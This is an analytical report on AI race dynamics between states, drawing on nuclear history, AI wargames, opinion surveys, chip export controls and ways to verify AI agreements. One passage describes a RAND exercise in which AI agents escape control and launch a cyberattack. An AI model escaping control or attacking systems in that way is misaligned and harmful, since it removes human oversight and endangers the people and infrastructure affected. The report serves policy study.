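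Talks in Geneva ended without a deal on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a longer war. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported American strikes and Iranian drone attacks in the Gulf as late as mid-November.

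Iran says it will not let inspectors return to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the missing stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, which the IAEA believes would be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the programme. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the agency's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

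The strikes destroyed much of Iran's equipment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). There is also no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb. But the attackers have lost track of Iran's most dangerous material. Satellites can only monitor places that analysts know about, and the agency has never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

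The first lesson for MAIM is that a blocker may have to keep attacking. The second is that the threat of sabotage may discourage inspections, though Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will encourage them. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using inspections as cover for military strikes. A rival that expected attacks on its data centres might well make the same arguments.

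### Agreements

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by agreement failed while only the United States had them. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first.

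Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Stalin might have rejected any terms, since his scientists started their first reactor that December, five days before the United Nations commission voted on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union abstained, and the plan failed. Amodei's proposal to slow AI has a similar problem, because China would join last.

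The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious, and it has lasted. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but even today only nine do.

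The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, because many members never wanted them and others relied on American protection. Iraq cheated while it was a member, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agreement that some members break can still be useful if one member's cheating does not ruin the others. A moratorium on superintelligence would have much less room for error if premise 2 is true.

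The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows how a state can secretly break a ban that has no inspections. The treaty banned a whole class of weapons, and the Soviet Union was among its main sponsors. Yet the Soviet government was already expanding a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some Soviet officials wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating too.

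In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a treaty violation but did not learn the size of the weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty on an enormous scale for well over a decade without the United States being able to prove it.

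The secret programme gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, since American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Even so, the case supports Aschenbrenner's suspicion of safety treaties, but only of those that nobody can check. It also suggests that verification should include protection for insiders who report violations, because a defector revealed what satellites had missed.

### Larger samples and forgotten cases

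Reasoning only from Osirak and the Manhattan Project gives a distorted picture, because dramatic events are easier to remember than abandoned plans. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes many such plans. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s, but the Americans declined. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme but made a deal instead.

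The number of attacks on nuclear infrastructure depends on the definition. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three discriminate attacks, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann include raids in wider wars and count 16 between 1942 and 2007. They find that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay because they often missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

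The attacks that worked came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives such attacks the least support. States that relied on MAIM would face the same dilemma.

The effect of an attack also depends on how far the target has developed the technology. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may persuade a country with only a few facilities to give up, but a country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent. The United States and China are clearly in the latter group in AI. Their engineers would still know how to build frontier models after losing a data centre, though replacing the chips could take a long time.

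*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every instance they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target's government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Other researchers later reran the study's data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the cases were well chosen.

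The finding about retaliation is surprising because American officials rejected an attack on China partly for fear of retaliation. Leaders who feel threatened may plan attacks regardless of the consequences, then weigh those consequences before giving the order. So few attacks have been carried out that statistics can hardly separate the planning from the decision to attack.

In a study of 16 cases over five centuries, Graham Allison counted 12 in which a rising power's challenge to a ruling one ended in war. Neither of the two cases since 1945 ended in war, and a different choice of cases would give a different proportion. James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why such wars happen is more useful than the count. A rising state may offer its rival a generous bargain now, but it cannot credibly promise to honour the bargain once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while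 it still can.

Suppose a state's position is worth 60 today and will fall to 30 if a rival gets a new weapon. A war that is certain to prevent this would lower the state's position to 40, so the state should attack. If the rival has only an even chance of getting the weapon, waiting is worth 45 on average and the state should wait. It should also wait if the rival is certain to get the weapon unless stopped but an attack has only a 60 per cent chance of working, because attacking would then be worth 28 on average, compared with 30 for waiting.

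If the rival will gain a decisive advantage, the state's position falls to zero. Even the attack with a 60 per cent chance of success, which is worth 16, is then better than not attacking. The restraint of the 1950s and 1960s therefore offers limited reassurance, because American leaders disliked the idea of a Soviet or Chinese bomb but did not expect it to leave them helpless.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

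The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for government behaviour that did not depend on the physics of the bomb. Governments misjudged their rivals' progress in 1942, 1949 and 1964, and they would have to judge AI projects on similarly incomplete evidence. They also found it hard to promise restraint while they were ahead.

AI development differs from the early nuclear programs in who owns the projects. Governments ran the Manhattan Project and its Soviet counterpart and could have closed them by order. Private companies with customers and investors make the leading AI systems, so a government that wants to stop AI development may first have to overcome opposition from a powerful industry at home. Private companies mattered in nuclear history too, but mainly as suppliers. Iraq, for example, obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany.

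Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian uses. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. But a country could give up nuclear power and lose only one source of electricity, whereas AI is spreading through most kinds of office work. Limits on AI would be more expensive, and attacks on data centres would hurt more people who had nothing to do with a weapon.

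AI is much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, even with stolen designs, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model could run it immediately on suitable chips. A theft could therefore quickly end a state's lead in AI, and destroying the data centre where the model was trained would not destroy the copies. Training a stronger model still takes a lot of hardware, so the nuclear comparison works better for chips than for software.

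We cannot learn from any nuclear case how a government would behave if it feared that its own weapon might turn on it. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk and the Stuxnet worm both escaped, but neither could make plans or resist attempts to contain it. Biological weapons are still closer to AI than nuclear weapons are in several respects. They can spread by themselves, come from ordinary laboratories, and are hard for inspectors to distinguish from medicine. Supporters of a moratorium should probably study the failure of the biological convention at least as closely as the relative success of the nuclear treaty.

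The balance of power between attacker and target may matter most. Israel and the United States attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran when none of them had nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but held back. The nearest to an exception is Iraq, which fired missiles at Dimona in nuclear-armed Israel in 1991, during a war it was already losing, and missed. No state has carried out a peacetime air strike on a great power's nuclear programme. Delaney's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that a frightened China would forcibly delay American AI therefore looks high if it means open attack. It is more plausible if it means covert sabotage like Stuxnet, though Stuxnet delayed Iran by only about a year and the United States would have far more resources to repair the damage.

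## Wargames and opinion surveys

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence. Researchers can put people in that position for a few hours in a wargame, or survey them about what they expect and what they want done. Both methods provide better evidence about people's beliefs than about AI, but those beliefs matter because even mistaken ones can be enough to start a war.

### What a wargame can show

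In a wargame, participants play governments, companies or officials in an invented crisis, and a facilitator decides the consequences of their choices. Researchers can see how people reason when short of time and information, which options they overlook, and where a sensible-looking plan fails once an opponent reacts.

Wargames cannot show how likely an outcome is. If 30 games out of 43 ended in war, a government could not conclude that the real chance of war was 70 per cent, because every game would share the designers' assumptions about what the technology can do and what players may try. Running more games under the same rules would reduce random error but would not correct any mistakes in those assumptions.

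### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and a large technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree". Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then determines the results using dice and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. At the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", roughly what others call AGI. A team that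 deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, and such professionals were a majority in at least 10. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Britain hosted 21 games and the United States seven. Eight were online, and none took place in China.

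In the wargames, the companies usually raced, and each side's company sided with its own government. Often more than one team reached transformative AI on the last turn. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Many of these were cyberattacks, but some players sent troops, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but did not stop them.

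Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Players rarely prioritized the audits that might have caught the cheating. The facilitator offered almost every team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between rivals, and in some of them the players paused before reaching AGI.

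The paper doesn't count how many games ended in conflict or cooperation. According to its summary, the losers of races "often" turned to military action, while Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that they "sometimes" did. The facilitators had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. So the games show that well-informed people find attacking the leader in a race a natural move, but not how often they do it.

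Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the trailing side will feel justified in attacking unless a treaty has already guaranteed its independence. Over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a treaty protected Western states. Such a treaty would answer premise 3, that other states cannot trust the holder of superintelligence. But they admit that only very robust safeguards could stop the winner from breaking its promise, and that rivals would have to inspect one another's most secret projects to check that they were in place.

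### How far the rules and players produce the result

The game's design partly determined some of the findings. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they set the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Governments usually reacted too late, which is unsurprising given these choices. Military and cyber power also counted towards victory, which gave players a reason to build them up.

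The outcome also depends on dice. Each team that deploys transformative AI rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each roll had a 70 per cent chance of success, the game would end well 49 per cent of the time with two deployments and 34 per cent with three, however wisely the teams had played until then.

Players may also behave more recklessly when they know the game is about to end, because nobody can punish them afterwards and they don't have to live with the results. Abraham and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, where the threat of punishment stops working once AGI is near. Real leaders would probably be less sure that they had reached the last turn.

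Early versions of the game included other teams, but those without advanced AI research of their own could do little and rarely changed the outcome. Later versions mostly left them out, so the games can't test whether a coalition of middle powers could restrain the leaders.

The choice of players affects the portrayal of China most. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies. In the games, China was usually steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This portrayal may be accurate, but it is evidence of how Westerners interested in AI imagine Chinese leaders. Even American players found it hard to switch between a Democratic president and a Republican one.

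CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise on cyber conflict in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that AI players may have biases from their training and tend to give wrong answers confidently. An agent that has learned from past hacking may also be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would act if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

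Designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. Half the groups might play a version in which nuclear forces remain safe from a rival's AI, and the other half a version in which they are vulnerable. The rate of attacks in either version would mean little by itself, but a large difference between the two rates would suggest that premise 2, the decisive advantage, was leading players to attack.

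### Crisis exercises for officials

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Each run lasts two hours, which is long enough to bring out disagreements but not to resolve them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to the choice between building and blocking. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

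The participants' advice depended on what they believed about AI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

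These disagreements closely match premises 2 and 4, so the four-premise argument seems to capture what divides people who have to give advice. But the participants could not settle the technical questions. They had to judge a foreign project from intelligence reports and a domestic one from the claims of a company that wanted help. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself. China's decision was scripted, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would respond to the Americans' choice.

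Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four exercises about a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. Participants most needed to know who or what was responsible. This finding is awkward for MAIM because, if rivals routinely sabotaged one another's AI projects, a government might mistake a loss of control for an enemy attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

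In July 2026 RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* described sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. A middle power might therefore regulate its own companies well and still be exposed to a model developed elsewhere. The ministers also had trouble deciding when a wave of attacks became a national crisis.

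Canada's government held a full-day exercise with the research institute CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging possibilities, but calls its findings preliminary.

### What AI researchers expect

The 2047 estimate mentioned earlier comes from the best-known survey of AI researchers, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey's timing estimates varied greatly with the wording of the question. Researchers gave 2047 when asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when asked the same about every *occupation*. The two answers should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

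The questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning control probably made a particular kind of disaster easier to imagine. The averages were higher, at about 14 to 19 per cent depending on the wording, because a minority gave very high estimates.

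Survey results also depend partly on which experts are asked. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-term effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave 24 per cent, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 8 per cent. People who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to study AGI, or studying it may persuade them that it is dangerous.

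### Where the 15 per cent comes from

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* justifies its 15 per cent risk of catastrophe with these two surveys. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The paper treats 15 per cent as a reasonable figure in between, but doesn't calculate it from the answers.

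The risk figure strongly affects the model's conclusions. The cost of catastrophe at which equal rivals can sustain a pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9 on the model's scale if the risk were 5 per cent, and fall to about 0.5 if it were 31 per cent.

The surveys also measure a different risk from the one in the model. Researchers estimated how likely AI is to end badly, presumably considering both careful and careless development. The model uses the chance of disaster if a *racing* state wins, which could be considerably higher. A government could reasonably use the surveys to reject the idea that the risk is negligible, but not to choose between 5 and 15 per cent.

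### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI for now. This figure includes both people who wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable and people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Five per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. A sample of that size has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points.

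The institute was promoting a prohibition on superintelligence at the time, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which cites the poll, has two authors who work there. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the paper's supporting evidence is weak. It cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 64 per cent, but that poll was taken in May 2023, more than two years earlier, and found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could pose risks to humanity. Many supporters of racing believe that too and still want to build superintelligence first.

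The paper also argues that the public is becoming more worried, and cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But its evidence comes from three different questions, and pollsters would have to ask the same question repeatedly to establish a trend.

Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and polls found that about 60 per cent of Americans supported the pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a wording it considered more neutral and still found a majority, with 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

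Whether a question mentions foreign competition probably matters more to a government. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership, surveyed just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025. About 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Also, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could quote either figure, and many respondents must have agreed with both. To learn which goal respondents would give up, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should delay AI development if China did not, and whether it should do so if China agreed to inspections.

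Chinese opinion is harder to interpret. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and people who like today's AI products can still fear superintelligence.

In April 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the proposed six-month pause. Only about 27 per cent supported it, less than half the level in the American polls, but around nine in ten wanted compulsory safety and ethics rules for large models used in public services. The sample was small and not representative. The letter came from an American organisation when American companies were well ahead, so some respondents may have seen a pause as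 a way to protect that lead. The Global Times later saw Amodei's proposal the same way.

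## Technical studies of slowing rivals and checking agreements

A government can slow a rival or hold it to an agreement only if it can control something the rival needs. AI needs data, algorithms and compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* why compute is the usual choice. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, withhold or guard, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Specialised AI chips also outperform other hardware by so much that serious developers need them. A few companies make the best chips, and most of these go into large data centres that satellites can see.

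### From chip-making machines to data centres

To make an AI chip, a factory first uses a lithography machine to print circuit patterns on silicon, producing logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Another company stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant mounts logic and memory side by side so that data can move quickly between them. Server makers then build the chips into large machines, which they sell to data centres.

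The table shows who leads at each step. Most of it comes from Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, and the ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Step | Who leads | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | Cannot buy the most advanced machines and will probably not make its own before 2030 |
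| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC's best process fits in about half as many transistors per square millimetre |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | About two generations behind |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei is three to four years behind |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 71 per cent of AI compute | Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent and rent more abroad |

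The United States leads in only two of these steps, so it needs allied governments to control the others. Controls on the early steps are slow to take effect but hard to evade. Lithography machines, for example, are huge, have few possible buyers and need their maker's engineers to keep them running. Controls on finished chips take effect sooner but are easier to evade, because thousands of companies buy and resell servers and a customer can use a server remotely from another country.

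How much a control slows a rival depends on the scarcest part the rival still lacks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Memory is now the bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers provided that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

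### The controls and China's supply

Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI compute market before the export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei has not replaced the supply that the controls cut off. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, most of which are far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute. The real difference is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature.

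Estimates of China's total compute depend on what is counted. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies own a smaller share of the world's stock, 5 per cent, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), which would be about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. These differences help explain why estimates of the American advantage range from 7:1 to 16:1. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because the data are opaque.

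Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It then estimated how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each sells, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

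Two other estimates fall in the same range. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Trade records are more independent evidence. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

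Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving his company's chips, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reported. Chinese companies also have less need to smuggle chips if they can rent computing capacity. They lease about 65 per cent of capacity in Johor, a data-centre hub in Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Until November, American controls applied to where chips were sent but not to who used them.

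The controls have leaked badly but have not failed. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only about 7 per cent of the world's stock, and grey-market buyers may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Licensed sales could matter more than smuggling. The Korea Times reports that American companies have approval to sell China about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100. If the companies delivered all these chips, they would supply roughly as much compute as Huawei makes in 2026, and more than Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

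### The gap between models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, though its estimate covered only cyber tasks. ChinaTalk put Chinese models overall six to seven months behind. A critic of the controls could fairly ask why Chinese models are so close if China has so much less compute.

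None of these gaps measures the effect of the controls, which depends on how far behind China would be without them. China's best models could be six months behind entirely because of the controls, or they could have been just as far behind without them. Epoch's figure for open models also doesn't compare countries, because American companies can release open models and Chinese companies can keep theirs closed.

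Chinese companies have also made up for scarce chips by other means. ChinaTalk thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind without help from American models, so distillation, which means training on those models' outputs, may be hiding half the effect of the shortage. An analyst at the research company Omdia told AFP that Chinese companies also still train on Nvidia chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips for DeepSeek's V4 model, which came out in April 2026. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, needs far more compute than the later ones, so V4 does not necessarily show that Huawei's chips are good enough.

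Test scores may also not show the effect of a chip shortage, because a company short of chips can put most of them into one good model and then have too few to serve customers or run experiments. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could lower prices and weaker demand.

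### What erodes a lead

A country could lose its lead in AI overnight if a rival stole its best model. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign governments would take a level of security never seen before. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. Chip controls would still be useful after a theft, because a thief with a ninth as many chips could run only about a ninth as many copies of the model.

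Distillation is slower than theft but harder to prevent, because the rival can train its model on answers that the leader sells to ordinary customers. A company can limit suspicious accounts or withhold its best model, but both cost it revenue. Rivals can also freely use published research. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and developers everywhere have built on it since.

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls over time even if nobody copies anything. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. Suppose a follower has a ninth of the leader's chips and both devote the same share to training. The follower could match the leader's present model in about two years without any new chips, or in about 15 months if it also doubled its chips every year. The 15-month figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate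 for China without help from American models, though this may be a coincidence.

Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's progress, but they cannot permanently stop it from developing any particular ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI publication, concedes that an agreement might be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. On the evidence above, the United States has neither controls that strong nor security that strong.

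### Checking an agreement in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks in checking an agreement. Inspectors must confirm that chips did what their owner declared, and they must look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The paper, which RAND released before formal peer review, describes six largely independent layers of checks and treats satellite images as a supplement. The table groups some of these layers and adds chip registries.

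| Layer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Construction, cooling and heavy electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing | In use for large sites |
| Chip registries | Missing chips and unexplained purchases | Smuggled chips and unreported production | Partial records exist |
| Features built into chips | What a chip has been running | Work on older or compromised chips | Some features are common, but the full system has unsolved problems |
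| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Sites without the devices, and well-disguised work | Mostly designs |
| Inspections and interviews | Contradictions between people, records and equipment | Unknown sites and convincing lies | Familiar methods, but unproven for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of secret project, including research | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Could start soon |

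Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. Analysts identified which parts were for AI from the cooling equipment, and judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because spinning fans had left marks in the images. By August 2026 they put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, but they could not tell what it was computing. Epoch's public database covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent), though intelligence agencies presumably see more.

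A registry would start with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Nvidia says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity. The tool may help American officials, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word in a treaty.

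The same distrust affects checks built into chips, because each side would fear that the other's manufacturer had tampered with them. Separate devices that both sides have examined could avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one such device, which would monitor all the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips and record a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprint with what the owner declares. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

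Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If 2 per cent of the declared work were false, and rerunning false work always revealed it, 150 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false item. The data centre could report only whether the work matched the declaration, so inspectors would not need to see the model. This partly answers Vaynman and Volpe's worry about inspectors learning secrets. But Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that code and data could be designed to fool such checks.

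Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms. Five years is still a long time if superintelligence is close. The checks also need testing by people who try to defeat them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for such tests, and Baker and colleagues were still calling for them a year later.

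Inspections and whistleblower programmes need much less new technology. But inspection has been weak under export controls. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave checks on customers to local salespeople, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. An agreement would need inspectors with no stake in the sale.

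Whistleblowers become more useful as a project grows. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody reports it is about 87 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total falls to about 18 per cent. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for years despite the programme's huge staff, so fear and loyalty can make each person's chance of reporting very small.

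### Whether anyone would notice a hidden training run

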